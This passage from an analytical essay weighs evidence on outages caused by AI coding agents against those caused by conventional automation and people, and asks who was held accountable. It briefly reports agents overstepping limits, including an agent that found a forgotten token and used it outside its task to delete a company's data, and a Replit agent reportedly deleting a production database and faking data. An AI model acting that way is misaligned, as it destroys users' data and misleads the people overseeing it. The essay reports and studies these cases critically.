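Conventional automation has caused much larger failures than Kiro did. In October 2025, an AWS outage lasted 15 hours and took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes it to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process finishes first. The fault was in the software that manages internet addresses, and it erased the address of a database service that much of AWS depends on. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation. Fortune (2021) reported that a program meant to make the AWS network more reliable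 set off a cascade of failures in December 2021.

A company can also do great damage when people are in charge of the release. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. An automatic check that should have rejected the file had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but many computers could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them one by one. The company had sent the file to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to one computer in a hundred first, and someone had watched the result, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

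These cases weaken the idea that people guarded software until agents displaced them, but they don't show that agents are harmless. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a system fails, with a person called only if the agent gets stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, sees this as putting automation in control of a system, and regards agents as the most complex software people have built. In 2021, a tool for keeping the network healthy brought it down. The AWS employee quoted earlier said engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

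Agents also make it harder to confirm that a fix worked. Once engineers have found a race condition, they can remove it and test the exact sequence of events that triggered it. But an agent may respond differently to the same request the next time, so one successful run after a fix is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

### The outages of November 2026

People are now quick to suspect AI when technology fails, as they were during a cluster of failures in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists the failures. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple and the National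 Security Agency had outages the next day.

On 17 November Fortune ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". A day later, in the same magazine, Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, gave AI a much more indirect role. Organisations were rushing to install patches for security flaws that AI had found, and some of the patches made systems fail. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave that explanation for the NSA's outage. In that case AI did its job by finding the flaws, and the failure came when people hurried to fix them. The Week was asking by then whether "AI-driven outages" were the new normal, in an article by Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

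The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that its outage did not stem from AI or agents, and traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer. Ruling out a cyberattack doesn't establish who or what wrote the faulty code at JPMorgan Chase or Apple. Without that information, neither critics nor defenders of agents can use these outages as evidence.

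### Why lists of incidents give no failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the AI security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. It doesn't count how many tasks agents carried out over the same period or how often people doing similar work caused similar harm, so the cases don't show how often agents fail or how they compare with people.

Surveys of companies have the same problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. If each change independently causes an outage with probability p, the chance that an organisation has at least one outage in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 80% both for 160 changes with a p of 1% and for 1,600 changes with a p of 0.1%. The survey result would therefore be the same in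 both cases, although each change is ten times as likely to cause an outage in the first.

Human error is a poor baseline for judging AI. *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* (McCoy, 2026) cites an Uptime Institute survey in which nearly 40% of organisations had had a major outage from human error within three years. Comparing this with the figure for AI doesn't show that AI is twice as dangerous as people, because the survey counted only major outages and neither figure accounts for how much work people or AI did.

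Selective reporting also distorts the picture. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience online, and outsiders learned of the Kiro interruption only because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. Similar mistakes must happen elsewhere without anyone hearing of them, and engineers who delete databases by hand seldom make international news. A list also gives every incident the same weight. The Cost Explorer interruption, which prompted no customer inquiries, would count as much as the loss of an entire television season's edit, if Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is right.

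Entries in incident databases can also be wrong. The OECD's AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a permanent loss of data, but Lemkin recovered his data. The AI Incident Database qualifies nearly every claim about Kiro with "reportedly" or "allegedly", but a count of entries leaves out those qualifications.

Amazon could calculate how often changes involving AI tools cause incidents, since it can presumably tell which changes involved the tools and which caused incidents. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that outsiders could check.

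Individual cases are still useful for finding weaknesses. One reconstruction is enough to establish that an agent can find a forgotten token and use it to delete a company's data. Any company can search its own disks for such tokens without knowing how often such accidents happen.

### Who answered for the damage

Masad publicly accepted within days that Replit's design was at fault, and paid a refund. Google Cloud's chief executive took the blame for deleting the Australian fund's systems. Both companies explained what had happened, and Replit also bore a cost, so they came close to accountability in Bovens' sense, with customers and the press as the forum.

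In the PocketOS incident, Crane blamed the makers of the agent and the model as well as the host, Railway, while many people online blamed Crane. Railway changed its interface, and Tom's Hardware read the company's blog post as admitting some culpability. Each company controlled part of what happened. PocketOS stored the token, Railway made it too powerful, and Cursor supplied an agent that used it outside its assigned task. The terms of coding tools usually make the user responsible, but Crane says he did not know what the token could do.

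Amazon attributed both the Kiro interruption and the wiki incident to user error. The engineers were using AI tools that the company had been pressing staff to adopt, so they may be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But Amazon changed its controls after the Kiro interruption, which suggests it didn't see the engineer as the only problem.

In all four cases, someone who had not approved the agent's output beforehand could still explain the failure afterwards. This counts against the critics' claim that answerability is lost when agents work without oversight. However, these failures were easy to trace because each resulted from one command or one piece of advice. If a rule in unread code slowly miscalculated refunds, investigators would have no single event to look for.
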